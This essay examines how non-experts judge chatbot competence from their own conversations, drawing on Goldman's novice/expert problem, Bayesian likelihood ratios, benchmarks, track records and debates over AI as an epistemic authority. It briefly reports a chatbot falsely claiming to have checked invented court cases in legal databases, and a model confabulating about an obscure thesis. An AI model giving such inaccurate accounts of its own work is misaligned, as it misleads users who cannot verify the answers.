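# How non-experts judge AI competence from their own conversations

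## What is being judged, and on what evidence

Many people form their view of what artificial intelligence can do by talking to a chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Psychologists use the term "Theory of Machine" for people's beliefs about how such a system works, what it can do and how it will behave next. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, people form these beliefs quickly and with little effort from a few exchanges in natural language. But people mostly ask questions because they do not know the answers, which makes it hard for them to tell whether a reply was right.

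An invented case shows the difficulty. Ruth's hospital bill lists a blood test on two separate lines, and she asks a free chatbot whether she has been charged twice. It replies that one line covers drawing the blood and the other covers analysing it, and that both charges are normal. She asks what year Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, and it correctly answers 1685. Then she gives it a riddle about a man who pushes his car to a hotel and loses his fortune, and it answers that he was playing Monopoly. That evening she tells a friend that AI is astonishingly clever and will be doing her doctor's job in five years.

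Ruth already knew the solution to the riddle, and she could have checked the date in an encyclopedia. She accepted the answer about the bill on trust, although it was the only one with money at stake.

### Five things the verdict could be about

Her remark to her friend combines several judgements. She might mean a particular answer, such as the one about the two charges, or the product, which is the app on her phone with its search function and settings. She might also mean the model, the trained system that produces the text, and one product can contain several models. "AI" in general includes image generators, robot controllers and programs that predict protein shapes, none of which she has used. Her forecast is about systems that nobody has built yet.

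The name ChatGPT covers several models, so Ruth may not know which one answered her. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the October 2026 update put free users' chats on GPT-6 Luna and most paying users' chats on GPT-6 Sol, while the "Pro" reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra and voice conversations ran on another family of models.

The differences between models are large. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy and measured how often each model got a whole group of similar questions right on every attempt. GPT-6 Luna scored 25.6%, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI offers for its customers' hardest projects, scored 92.4%. Both ran at their highest effort setting, so the gap is not due to one model having less time to think.

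Models also change quickly. On the same measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, records that leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. A forecast needs some idea of the rate of change, and one evening's conversation can't provide that, though Ruth's forecast may still turn out to be right.

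### Competence, reliability and a single performance

Competence, or capability, is how well a system can do tasks of a given kind when conditions allow. Reliability is how often it does a task correctly in ordinary, repeated use. Ruth observed three performances, not the system's competence or reliability.

One good answer is not enough to show that a model has a capability, as *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it. A model has a capability only if its average score across a range of similar questions and phrasings stays significantly above a baseline, and only if small changes of wording leave the behaviour intact. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A bad answer could result from either. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which addresses developers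 looking for weaknesses in a model, treats a single failed question as "an observation rather than a diagnosis" because the model may have had bad luck when generating its answer, the question may have been ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread the reply. A single success is also inconclusive, since the model may have been lucky.

Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure competence and reliability separately. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers calculated a "ceiling" for each group, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts (four at each variant) succeeds, and a "floor", the chance that all 16 do. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and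 reached 100% on the ceiling, but averaged 85.8% on the floor.

If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get through 16 attempts without an error only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models do much better because their errors are concentrated in a few questions that a model gets wrong every time, while it never gets most questions wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the floor came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. A user who asks a question once cannot tell whether the model's success or failure on it is consistent.

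Engineers use "reliability" more broadly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as changing code or managing a database. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into consistency, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the damage a failure does. They found that over two years of model releases, large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A system scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The high score for constant failure makes sense in practice, because a tool that always fails at the same job is easy to plan around.

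Predictability involves calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated source gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Rabanser and colleagues score calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share that was right, and averaging the differences, with more weight on larger groups. Good calibration is useful but limited, because a source that gives every answer with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. Ruth, like the chatbot, can be poorly calibrated, for example if she feels 95% sure of answers that turn out to be right 75% of the time.

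### Two ways to be a novice

A novice here is someone who cannot check an answer directly because they lack knowledge of the subject or of AI. These two gaps are easy to confuse because Ruth, with her hospital bill, has both.

Knowledge of the subject lets a person tell whether a chatbot's answer is right, but it takes some knowledge of AI to judge what that result shows about anything else. A cardiologist who asks about a drug interaction can see at once whether the reply is right, but may not know whether the next reply will be, whether the paid version would have done better, or whether a slightly different question would have produced a different dose. A machine-learning engineer knows a good deal about all of that but cannot tell whether the dose would kill the patient. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's novice/expert problem, how someone without expertise can have good reason to trust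 one supposed expert over another, is about ignorance of the subject. People judging chatbots may also be ignorant of AI, including many who are experts in their own field.

### What lies behind an answer

The text on Ruth's screen comes from a large language model, which is a huge set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training the model's predictions are close to random, but they improve as the weights change little by little over millions of sentences. The model answers a question in the same way, predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Several continuations are usually plausible ("right", "around", "back") and the choice between them is partly random,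 so the same question can get different answers on different days.

A model with only this training is hard to talk to. In an explainer for the public, OpenAI (2023) gave the example of someone who asks for a story about a princess and gets a continuation of the request, "about a princess who loves horses", instead of a story. To fix this, the company has people write sample answers and rate the model's answers, then trains the model further on both. Training on the ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it was standard across the industry by 2023.

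Greater accuracy was one of the stated aims of that training, but a rating is a person's reaction to a text. Raters will reward accuracy if they check the facts, and whatever looks accurate if they can't. Ruth is also judging by her reaction to a text, which is the kind of reaction that training has already worked to improve, whether or not the facts improved too.

The reply can also depend on the tools and settings in the app. Free users of ChatGPT can have it search the web, analyse data and read uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, so the date of the Edict may have come from a web page that the model had just read. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* introduced a slider that lets paying users choose how much thought goes into each response, and a "Think" button for free users. Such settings can change how well a model performs. When Kelly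 and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low effort to its highest setting, its score for getting every attempt right rose from 35.3% to 67.6%.

The last factor is the user's prompt, meaning whatever Ruth typed or uploaded. If she described the bill from memory and left out the billing codes, the chatbot answered a vaguer question than the one she had in mind.

### How researchers test the same thing

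Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, contrasts two ways to support a claim that a model has, say, mathematical ability. A person can ask it some mathematics questions and form an impression, as Ruth does. Or a researcher can use a benchmark, a curated set of questions that anyone can put to any model. The benchmark's advantages are that the right answers are known beforehand, there are hundreds or thousands of questions, and every model gets the same ones.

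Benchmark testing has its own weaknesses. Models may have seen the questions during training, and answer keys contain mistakes. Kearns notes that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically. Even without these problems, a test may not measure the ability it is named for. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, calls for better practice in establishing that validity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is on messier, real tasks.

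Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. While writing their test, Kelly and colleagues tried easy questions on a set of models and kept only those that at least one model got wrong. Models would presumably do better on easy questions in general than the test's failure rates suggest.

So a benchmark score is also indirect evidence of competence, but there is far more of that evidence than Ruth has, and it is collected under better-controlled conditions.

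### Cues and likelihood ratios

Nobody can observe competence directly. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on users' trust, makes the same point about trustworthiness, which users infer from cues and may overestimate or underestimate. A cue is an observable feature of an answer or a speaker that a judge takes as a sign of competence or incompetence, such as an assured tone, a list of sources, or a blunder.

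How much a cue should move someone depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the cue is from a competent source than from an incompetent one. The rule for using it is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the chance that the source is competent divided by the chance that it is not. Prior odds are the odds before the cue appears, and posterior odds are the odds afterward.

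Suppose that two out of three mechanics in a town are competent, so the odds that a randomly chosen mechanic is competent are 2 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of competent mechanics test-drive a car before quoting a price, and 20% of incompetent ones do. The likelihood ratio of a test drive is 80/20, or 4, so a customer who sees the mechanic take the car out should raise the odds from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Now suppose that 60% of both competent and incompetent mechanics wear clean overalls. The likelihood ratio is 60/60, or 1, so clean overalls should leave the odds unchanged, even if the customer finds them reassuring.

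The same calculation works for chatbots. On single attempts in the test by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 74.8%. Given three questions drawn at random from the test, Astra would get all three right about 94% of the time and Luna about 42%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.2. Someone who starts from even odds on which of the two they are talking to should be about 69% confident that it is the stronger model after seeing three right answers.

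Even this overstates the strength of Ruth's evidence. Her date and her riddle are both famous, and if strong and weak models alike nearly always get such questions right, the ratio for a right answer falls towards 1. She could tell only that the third answer, about the bill, sounded right, so the ratio that matters there is how much more often a competent source produces a right-sounding answer than an incompetent one does.

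People who apply the formula by feel can easily misuse it. The ratios can be multiplied only if the cues are independent given the source's competence. If a polished style and a confident tone come from the same training, counting both is close to counting one twice. A ratio also applies only to a particular population of sources, so a cue that separates good doctors from bad ones may not separate good chatbots from bad ones. The ratio also depends on what is being judged, since a correct date is excellent evidence about that date but very weak evidence about what AI will do in five years.

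People respond to features of the conversation. In-Mind describes an experiment in which participants estimated quantities using advice that ChatGPT had generated beforehand. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation, and less when the explanation hinted that the advice might be poor, so they were not simply impressed by extra words. According to *Trust in AI* (2024), a cue leads to an accurate judgement only if it reflects the system's real quality, is available to the user, and is noticed and interpreted correctly. The share of billing questions that a chatbot gets right would be an excellent cue for Ruth, but it does not appear on her screen. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns of the opposite problem, prominent cues that affect people's trust but don't reflect the system's ability. People treat such a cue as if its ratio in the formula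 were 4 when it is actually 1.

Which features of a conversation, then, have a likelihood ratio far from 1, and do people weigh them accordingly?

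## How a novice can tell who is an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the question of how a novice can recognize an expert to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman was mainly responding to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought that laypeople can sometimes have good evidence about whom to trust, and he tried to identify its possible sources.

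Goldman's test case is the "novice/2-expert problem", in which two people who both claim expertise contradict each other and a novice has to decide which to believe. Another expert could compare their claims with her own opinions on the subject, but the novice has no such opinions, or too little confidence in them to use them. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He looks for similar checks on people who claim intellectual expertise.

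Ruth has only one source, and nobody is contradicting it. Grundmann's *Experts*, a later article that shares Goldman's title, distinguishes between choosing the better of two experts and telling a real expert from a false one. Ruth's task is closer to the second, though much the same evidence is relevant to both tasks.

### What a novice can check

Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice cannot find out for herself whether it is true, and "exoteric" if she can check it. The same statement can be esoteric for one person and exoteric for another, or change from one to the other over time. Goldman's example is the claim that the sun will be eclipsed in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether that was true, but anyone in a Santa Fe street on the day will be able to see. For Ruth, the claim that the lines on her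 bill add up to the total is exoteric, while the claim that hospitals normally charge separately for drawing blood and analysing it is esoteric.

A novice has "direct" justification for an expert's conclusion if she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support it. That is rarely possible when many of the premises are esoteric. But she may have "indirect" justification, in which she infers from how well the expert argued how much the expert probably knows, and from that infers that the conclusion is probably right. This is an inference to the best explanation of the expert's performance. Ruth makes the same kind of inference when she gets a clear answer about her bill and concludes that the machine is clever.

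Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments and rebuttals, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus similarly examines five methods people use to judge websites and strangers, and finds that most of them fail with chatbots. He does not claim to have proved that nobody should trust a chatbot, and some of his examples are from 2023 and are now out of date.

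### Arguments and rebuttals

In Goldman's example of indirect justification, one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages a reply. The novice can see who has rebuttals even though she cannot tell whether they are sound, and Goldman thinks this "dialectical superiority" is some sign of greater knowledge. He gives less weight to quick, smooth responses, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

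Grundmann doubts that even rebuttals are strong evidence of expertise, since a quack may produce as many as a real expert. Counting only *good* rebuttals would not help the novice, because she would need to be an expert to recognise them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that a well-prepared debater will always outshine a genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater.

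This evidence is even weaker when the supposed expert is a chatbot. Goldman's novice watches an opponent who knows the field try to expose the expert. If Ruth objects to the chatbot's answer about her bill, she is the opponent, and she knows nothing about hospital billing. If she asks it for the best case against its own answer, the same model writes both sides, and whichever side she asked for last may look stronger. Strong and weak models alike can nearly always produce some reply to an objection, so the likelihood ratio for "it had an answer to everything" is close to 1. Speed doesn't help either, because a small model that knows less may well reply faster than a large one.

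Style is also a less reliable sign of expertise in a language model than in a person. Magnus points out that people who can write like a physicist have usually picked up some physics, so an expert style is a fair sign of knowledge in people. A language model learns to write like an expert by training on text that experts wrote, and it can keep writing that way when the content is wrong. How much this misleads people is a question for experiments on fluent and confident speakers.

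A novice can still catch some errors without knowing the subject. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an idea in the philosophy of science, the answer attributed the name to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who has never heard of the thesis can see from its name that two of the three must be wrong. An answer that contradicts itself or gets the addition wrong also fails an exoteric test, but an answer that passes may be no more than plausible. Magnus adds that when a person makes a plausible claim in earnest, that can be reason enough to accept it if little is at stake. He would not extend this to chatbots, because their wording does not reliably distinguish reports from guesses.

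### Agreement from other sources

Ruth could ask a second chatbot the same question. If it agreed with the first, she would probably feel more confident, but whether that confidence is justified depends on how the two came to agree.

Goldman illustrates the danger with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who repeat the guru's opinion add nothing to it, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. He shows why with likelihood ratios. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y be two sources that both assert it. The ratio for their joint testimony is the product of two factors:

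[P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)]

The first factor is the weight of X's word alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X 80% of the time, regardless of whether X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts as further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

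Suppose Ruth asks two chatbots a yes-or-no question to which either answer is equally likely, and each chatbot is right about 90% of the time. A "yes" from the first multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 90/10, or 9, which raises the probability from 50% to 90%. If the second chatbot's mistakes were independent of the first's, its "yes" would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the probability to almost 99%. But suppose the second agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. Then its "yes" multiplies the odds by only 95/60, about 1.6, and the probability rises to about 93%.

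Chatbots are likely to share mistakes because their makers train them on large and overlapping parts of the internet, and two chatbots that search the web may find the same page. Goldman notes that even human experts who never influence each other directly are often influenced by the same third person. Magnus concludes that someone who consults several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better off than someone who asks once.

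Asking a chatbot the same question again in a fresh conversation can expose a mistake it makes only some of the time, because the answers will differ. If the chatbot makes the mistake every time, repeating the question won't expose it, and the consistent answers will make the chatbot look more trustworthy. Both kinds of mistake were common in the test by Kelly and colleagues.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects to what he calls the "non-independence principle" behind Goldman's argument. He holds that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. A follower's agreement could still be evidence if, for example, the follower chose carefully whom to follow. A pharmacist who has worked with ten cardiologists might now take one cardiologist's word on everything.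 When the two agree about a drug, the pharmacist hasn't thought about the drug separately, but a patient who knew nothing about the cardiologist still learns something from the pharmacist's choice of whom to trust.

As Goldman's formula implies, the pharmacist's agreement adds nothing if the patient already knows how reliable the cardiologist is. But novices usually don't know that, so followers can be informative about their leader, depending on how they chose whom to follow. Coady uses economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who went before them and ignore what they know themselves, to show what is true in Goldman's principle. He still ends with a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of people who agree. ChatGPT's enormous following is evidence of its quality to the extent that users found out for themselves whether it was right. A billion users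 who picked it because everyone else had, or because it sounded good, are little better evidence than a few.

For an independent check, Ruth needs a source other than the chatbot. She could call the billing office or ask her insurer how it classifies the two charges. Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should bother with the chatbot. One reason is that confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. Once the chatbot has told Ruth that one charge is for drawing the blood, she has a specific question to ask on the phone.

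### Credentials and other people's appraisals

Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement among experts. A medical school that awards a degree certifies that the graduate has mastered the methods and basic facts the school's experts accept. A novice who trusts the school can trust the doctor without understanding any medicine.

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a degree is its exam results, and leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine. These scores are strong evidence that a system can answer questions like those on the exam, but it is less clear what they show about the rest of a doctor's job. Medical boards designed their exams for people who have also spent years in classrooms and working under supervision on wards, so people who pass tend to have many abilities that the exam does not measure. A model has not had that training, so a novice can't assume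 that a pass is as good a sign of those other abilities in a model as it is in a person.

A credential also needs to belong to the candidate being judged. A doctor's diploma has her name on it, but an AI's exam result applies only to the model that took the exam, which may not be the model on Ruth's phone.

None of this evidence appears in an ordinary conversation. Ruth could ask the chatbot how good it is at medical billing, but Grundmann observes that asking people whether they are experts is little use, since false experts will say yes too. Magnus retells a case from 2023 in which a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. A chatbot with web search can now look up a case, so that reply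 might be true today. But the lawyer could not tell from the reply whether the chatbot had checked anything. A link to the decision would have been better, because he could have opened it.

Appraisals by specialists are more promising. Researchers who run benchmarks are what Goldman calls "meta-experts", people who can judge expertise. To use their results, a novice has to find them, match them to the model on her phone and decide which testers to believe. Levy thinks this last step only repeats the original problem, because someone who doesn't know which expert to trust often won't know which judge of experts to trust.

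### Interests and biases

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the other is more credible. Goldman thinks evidence of such a motive is often among the easiest for a novice to get. He cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have had better drugs to test, but a reader who knows these figures has reason to give less weight to a company-sponsored study that finds nothing wrong.

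A chatbot has no salary or reputation to protect, but it may still not be impartial, because its maker decides how to train it and earns money when people use it and pay for upgrades. For many questions the maker's interest is the same as the user's, since a product that gets hospital bills wrong will lose customers who notice. Their interests can differ when customers don't notice the mistakes, because the maker gains from answers that leave people satisfied, and an agreeable answer can satisfy them whether or not it is correct.

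Interests matter most when the question is about AI itself. If Ruth asks the chatbot whether AI will replace her doctor, or whether the paid version is worth the money, she is asking a company's product about the company's business. Comparing chatbots from different companies won't fully correct for this, since all the companies want the public to think well of AI. Goldman regards biases shared by a whole field as more serious than individual ones because outsiders have a harder time seeing them. His example is research communities that habitually exaggerate their results to attract funding.

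The conversation gives Ruth almost no evidence about this. She has to learn elsewhere who makes the chatbot and how that company earns its money. Even then, she can't tell from that which answers are affected, or by how much. Levy makes this point about climate science, where sceptics accuse mainstream scientists of chasing grants and scientists accuse sceptics of taking oil money. Levy thinks the two sides are not equally compromised, but that it takes expertise to see why.

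### Track records

Goldman considers a person's track record potentially the best evidence a novice can have. A novice who couldn't judge an answer when it was given may be able to check it later, because esoteric statements, which only experts can judge, can become exoteric. An astronomer predicts an eclipse, and on the day everyone can see it. A mechanic says that a certain repair will fix a car, and afterwards the car starts. If someone is repeatedly right on questions with so many possible answers that guessing would hardly ever succeed, a novice can infer that the person has some special knowledge. The novice can then also trust people whom the proven experts have trained or recommended.

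Much of what people ask chatbots to do is of this kind. A user follows the chatbot's instructions and the printer works again, or tries its spreadsheet formula and gets the total they had already worked out by hand. The conversation and what happens afterwards can give the user the evidence Goldman wants, even if they know nothing about printers or programming.

Other questions never become exoteric, or do so only in part. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces someone's brake pads. The driver can tell that the new pads work but not that the old ones needed replacing. Ruth's question about her bill is like this. If the hospital later cancels a charge, she will learn that something was wrong with the chatbot's answer. If nothing happens, she will learn very little, because a charge could still be a mistake that nobody has noticed.

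Levy also uses ChatGPT as an example of a track record that is easy to read, arguing that when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. That describes crashes better than errors, and the errors Ruth should worry about are well-written wrong answers. They look the same to her as right ones, so she counts them as successes.

People often test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", though the term here has nothing to do with confidence. The test works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the tester's did. Magnus found that it could fail badly with ChatGPT 3.5. When asked directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, the model replied that it had no information. When asked first about a well-known related topic, it often answered well and then wrote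 several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. A user who knew the related topic would have seen the good answer and trusted what the model wrote about the thesis.

A layperson is more likely to know a topic that many people have written about, and a model has also had plenty of training text on it. A thesis that appears in only a handful of papers is obscure to the layperson and scarce in the training text. The questions a novice can check therefore tend to be easier for the model than the ones she needs help with, so her record of its successes will overstate its competence.

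Chatbots' records also go out of date. Magnus calls them "moving targets", because engineers may adjust a model between one conversation and the next. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its maker may have fixed only that answer. A doctor changes slowly enough that last year's record still mostly applies to her, but Ruth's record from last year may concern a model that no longer runs.

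A short track record is weak evidence of competence. Suppose one model answers 95% of a certain kind of question correctly and another answers 90%, so the second makes twice as many mistakes. The better model will get 20 questions in a row right about 36% of the time, and the worse one about 12%. A perfect run of 20 checked answers is therefore only about three times as likely to come from the better model as from the worse one, if both were equally likely to be the one tested. Few people check 20 answers of the same kind before the next version comes out.

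### When everyone can see the track records

Huang, in *Track Records*, used a computer simulation of a scientific community and found that publishing full and accurate track records can backfire.

The simulated scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs. Some make larger random errors in their reasoning than others. Each then scores points for how well she predicted the toss, and everyone can see everyone else's average score. Each scientist also blends her own conclusion with the average opinion of the top scorers, and they differ in how heavily they rely on this advice and how many advisers they consult.

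Huang compared this with a version in which the scientists rated one another but ignored one another's opinions. Over 100 rounds, with many results averaged across 600 runs, the scientists who took advice from the top scorers had less accurate beliefs on average than those who worked alone. Taking advice also made the community worse at recognising its experts. The correlation between a scientist's standing and the accuracy of her beliefs grew strong over time when the scientists worked alone, but stayed much weaker when they took advice.

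The cause was early luck. After a few tosses, the top scorers are often people who happened to guess well, and everyone moves towards their opinions. Once opinions have converged, the scores can no longer separate good scientists from bad ones, because people with nearly identical beliefs make nearly identical predictions. Huang found that accuracy improved modestly when half of the scientists picked their advisers at random, and greatly when all of them waited until they had seen 50 tosses before taking any advice.

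Other models give more optimistic results. In one by Bruner and Holman (2022), which Huang discusses, scientists gradually learn whom to consult, and the reliable ones come to do the observing while the unreliable ones listen to them. Huang attributes the difference partly to this slow learning, which gives scientists a long time to explore before they settle on a favourite source. In both models, it helps to gather a good deal of evidence before making a habit of trusting someone.

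These simulations model scientists tossing coins and don't predict how chatbot users will behave, but the mechanism is relevant to how chatbots get their reputations. A new chatbot's first striking successes and first blunders circulate within hours, and many people form a view before it has a long record. Waiting was the best remedy in Huang's model, but it is hard to apply to a product that changes every few months. People who take their opinion of a chatbot from others who did the same also add no new observations, no matter how many of them there are.

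### Does it take an expert to use the evidence?

Besides doubting each kind of evidence, Levy makes a more general objection to Goldman. He accepts that people look at credentials, consensus, interests and track records, and that it is reasonable to do so, but he denies that this can help someone who does not already know whom to trust.

Consensus among experts is useful evidence if they are sufficiently independent, but scientists constantly and rightly depend on one another. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it, and co-authors rely on measurements they could not repeat. Judging how much dependence is healthy in climate science takes some expertise in climate science. Levy argues that in a serious dispute, assessing any item on Goldman's list takes similar expertise. He compares the novice who tries to settle such matters to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert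 who passes judgement in a field outside her own. If trespassing experts are unreliable, novices will be no better.

Levy argues that evidence of expertise lets people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse. Both use credentials in the same way, and the one who ends up with false beliefs may have been just as careful but started from worse sources.

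A journal reviewer suggested to Levy that novices could look for long-standing patterns of training and citation, which real experts have and cranks lack. Levy agreed that this exposes ordinary cranks but said it misses sophisticated imitators, who recruit people with real credentials and blame gatekeeping for their small numbers. Grundmann proposes that laypeople start from science as an institution, which selects its members by training, open competition and criticism, and then follow the consensus within it. Levy could reply that this is good advice for people who already trust science.

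Levy's argument is strongest for disputes such as those over climate change and pandemic policy, where both sides have articulate defenders and some of them are trying to deceive. Many questions that people ask chatbots are different. When a printer stops working, for example, no one is trying to mislead the public about the cause, and the owner can see whether the advice helped. Levy concedes that track records help in such cases, but says that people have usually already used the ones that are easy to read. They are less likely to have done so for chatbots, which are only a few years old and keep changing.

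Levy's diagnosis fits Ruth's bill better. She can't assess the answer, and to assess the chatbot she would have to rely on a tester, company or newspaper she already trusts. He recommends putting less effort into teaching novices to choose and more into making the signals around them match real reliability, as trade associations and regulation did for goods once buyers no longer knew the sellers. For example, a chatbot could display its error rate on billing questions, as measured by someone other than its maker.

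### Can a chatbot be an expert at all?

Some philosophers would deny that a chatbot was an expert even if it did well on all five kinds of evidence. Mizrahi (2025) sets out a common argument for this view in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. According to this argument, an epistemic authority, meaning someone whose word a novice should defer to, knows or understands much more about a subject than novices do. Knowing and understanding require beliefs, and language models have none, so they cannot be authorities.

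Rico Hauswald (2025), whose article Mizrahi criticises, noticed that people deal with chatbots in many of the same ways they deal with human authorities. He saw three possible responses: deny that chatbots are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. He chose the third. As Mizrahi reports it, Hauswald proposes that a user defers to a language model by treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for the user to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth, and the definition doesn't require the model to have a mind.

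Mizrahi offers two arguments against giving chatbots this status. The first relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. If language models produce bullshit in this sense, Mizrahi argues, they do not deserve the respect due to an authority. The second is that a language model cannot take responsibility for what it says, and nobody can hold it to account.

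Hauswald's reply in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective has a fair question as its title: *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* People rightly believe thermometers, which have no concern for the truth. This concern matters in human experts largely because people who lack it won't bother to check their claims. A language model has to rely on training and tools for accuracy instead, and tests can measure how accurate it is.

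Magnus would object that a chatbot has only a model of how people talk, with no independent connection to the world they talk about. He imagines a language model that has learned chess from game records mixed with everything chess players say to each other. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on records of the board game Othello and found good evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus considers this counterexample and replies that their model was trained only on Othello games, whereas a chatbot's representation of the game is mixed up with Shakespeare's play. His argument gives a reason to expect occasional errors but doesn't show how frequent they are. The best models' high scores in the test by Kelly and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with a general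 indifference to getting things right.

Mizrahi's point about accountability holds even if a chatbot is highly reliable. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Given the thermometer example, this seems too strong as a claim about belief, but it is more convincing as a claim about what novices lose. If a hospital's billing clerk gives Ruth wrong information, she can complain to the hospital. The prospect of complaints gives the clerk a reason to be careful, which is useful evidence about the clerk even if Ruth never complains.

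*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible ordinary testifier, meaning a source that people believe by default, as when someone tells them a road is closed. DuVall also considers Goldman's criteria for being an expert outdated for language models.

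Goldman's definition of an expert requires a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to use it to answer new questions. Grundmann thinks that defining experts by their true beliefs, or even by reliable answers, includes people who are not experts. In his example, Max cannot do any advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, instantly answers anything Max asks him. Max can therefore answer almost any mathematical question correctly, yet he is plainly not a mathematician. Grundmann thinks an expert must also have more of the evidence than most people and reason better from it.

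A chatbot that could repeat what experts had written but couldn't work out new problems would be in Max's position. The ability to work out new problems matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what AI can do, but less to someone with a single question. That person would do well to ask Max as long as Andrew is answering his phone. But Max's manner would be the same if Andrew didn't pick up and Max had to guess.

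## Fluency, length and confidence as signs of competence

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject can judge the answer only by how it reads, just as people who question Max can judge him only by his manner.

Fluency, length and expressed confidence are easy to confuse. Fluency is how smoothly an answer reads and how easily the reader takes it in. Carpenter et al., who study how students judge their own learning, use the word for the perceived ease of processing information, so fluency depends on the reader as well as the text. A page of tensor calculus may be fluent to a physicist but hard for most other readers. Length is the number of words. Expressed confidence is how sure the source claims or appears to be, whether through a number, a phrase such as "I'm certain" or an assured tone.

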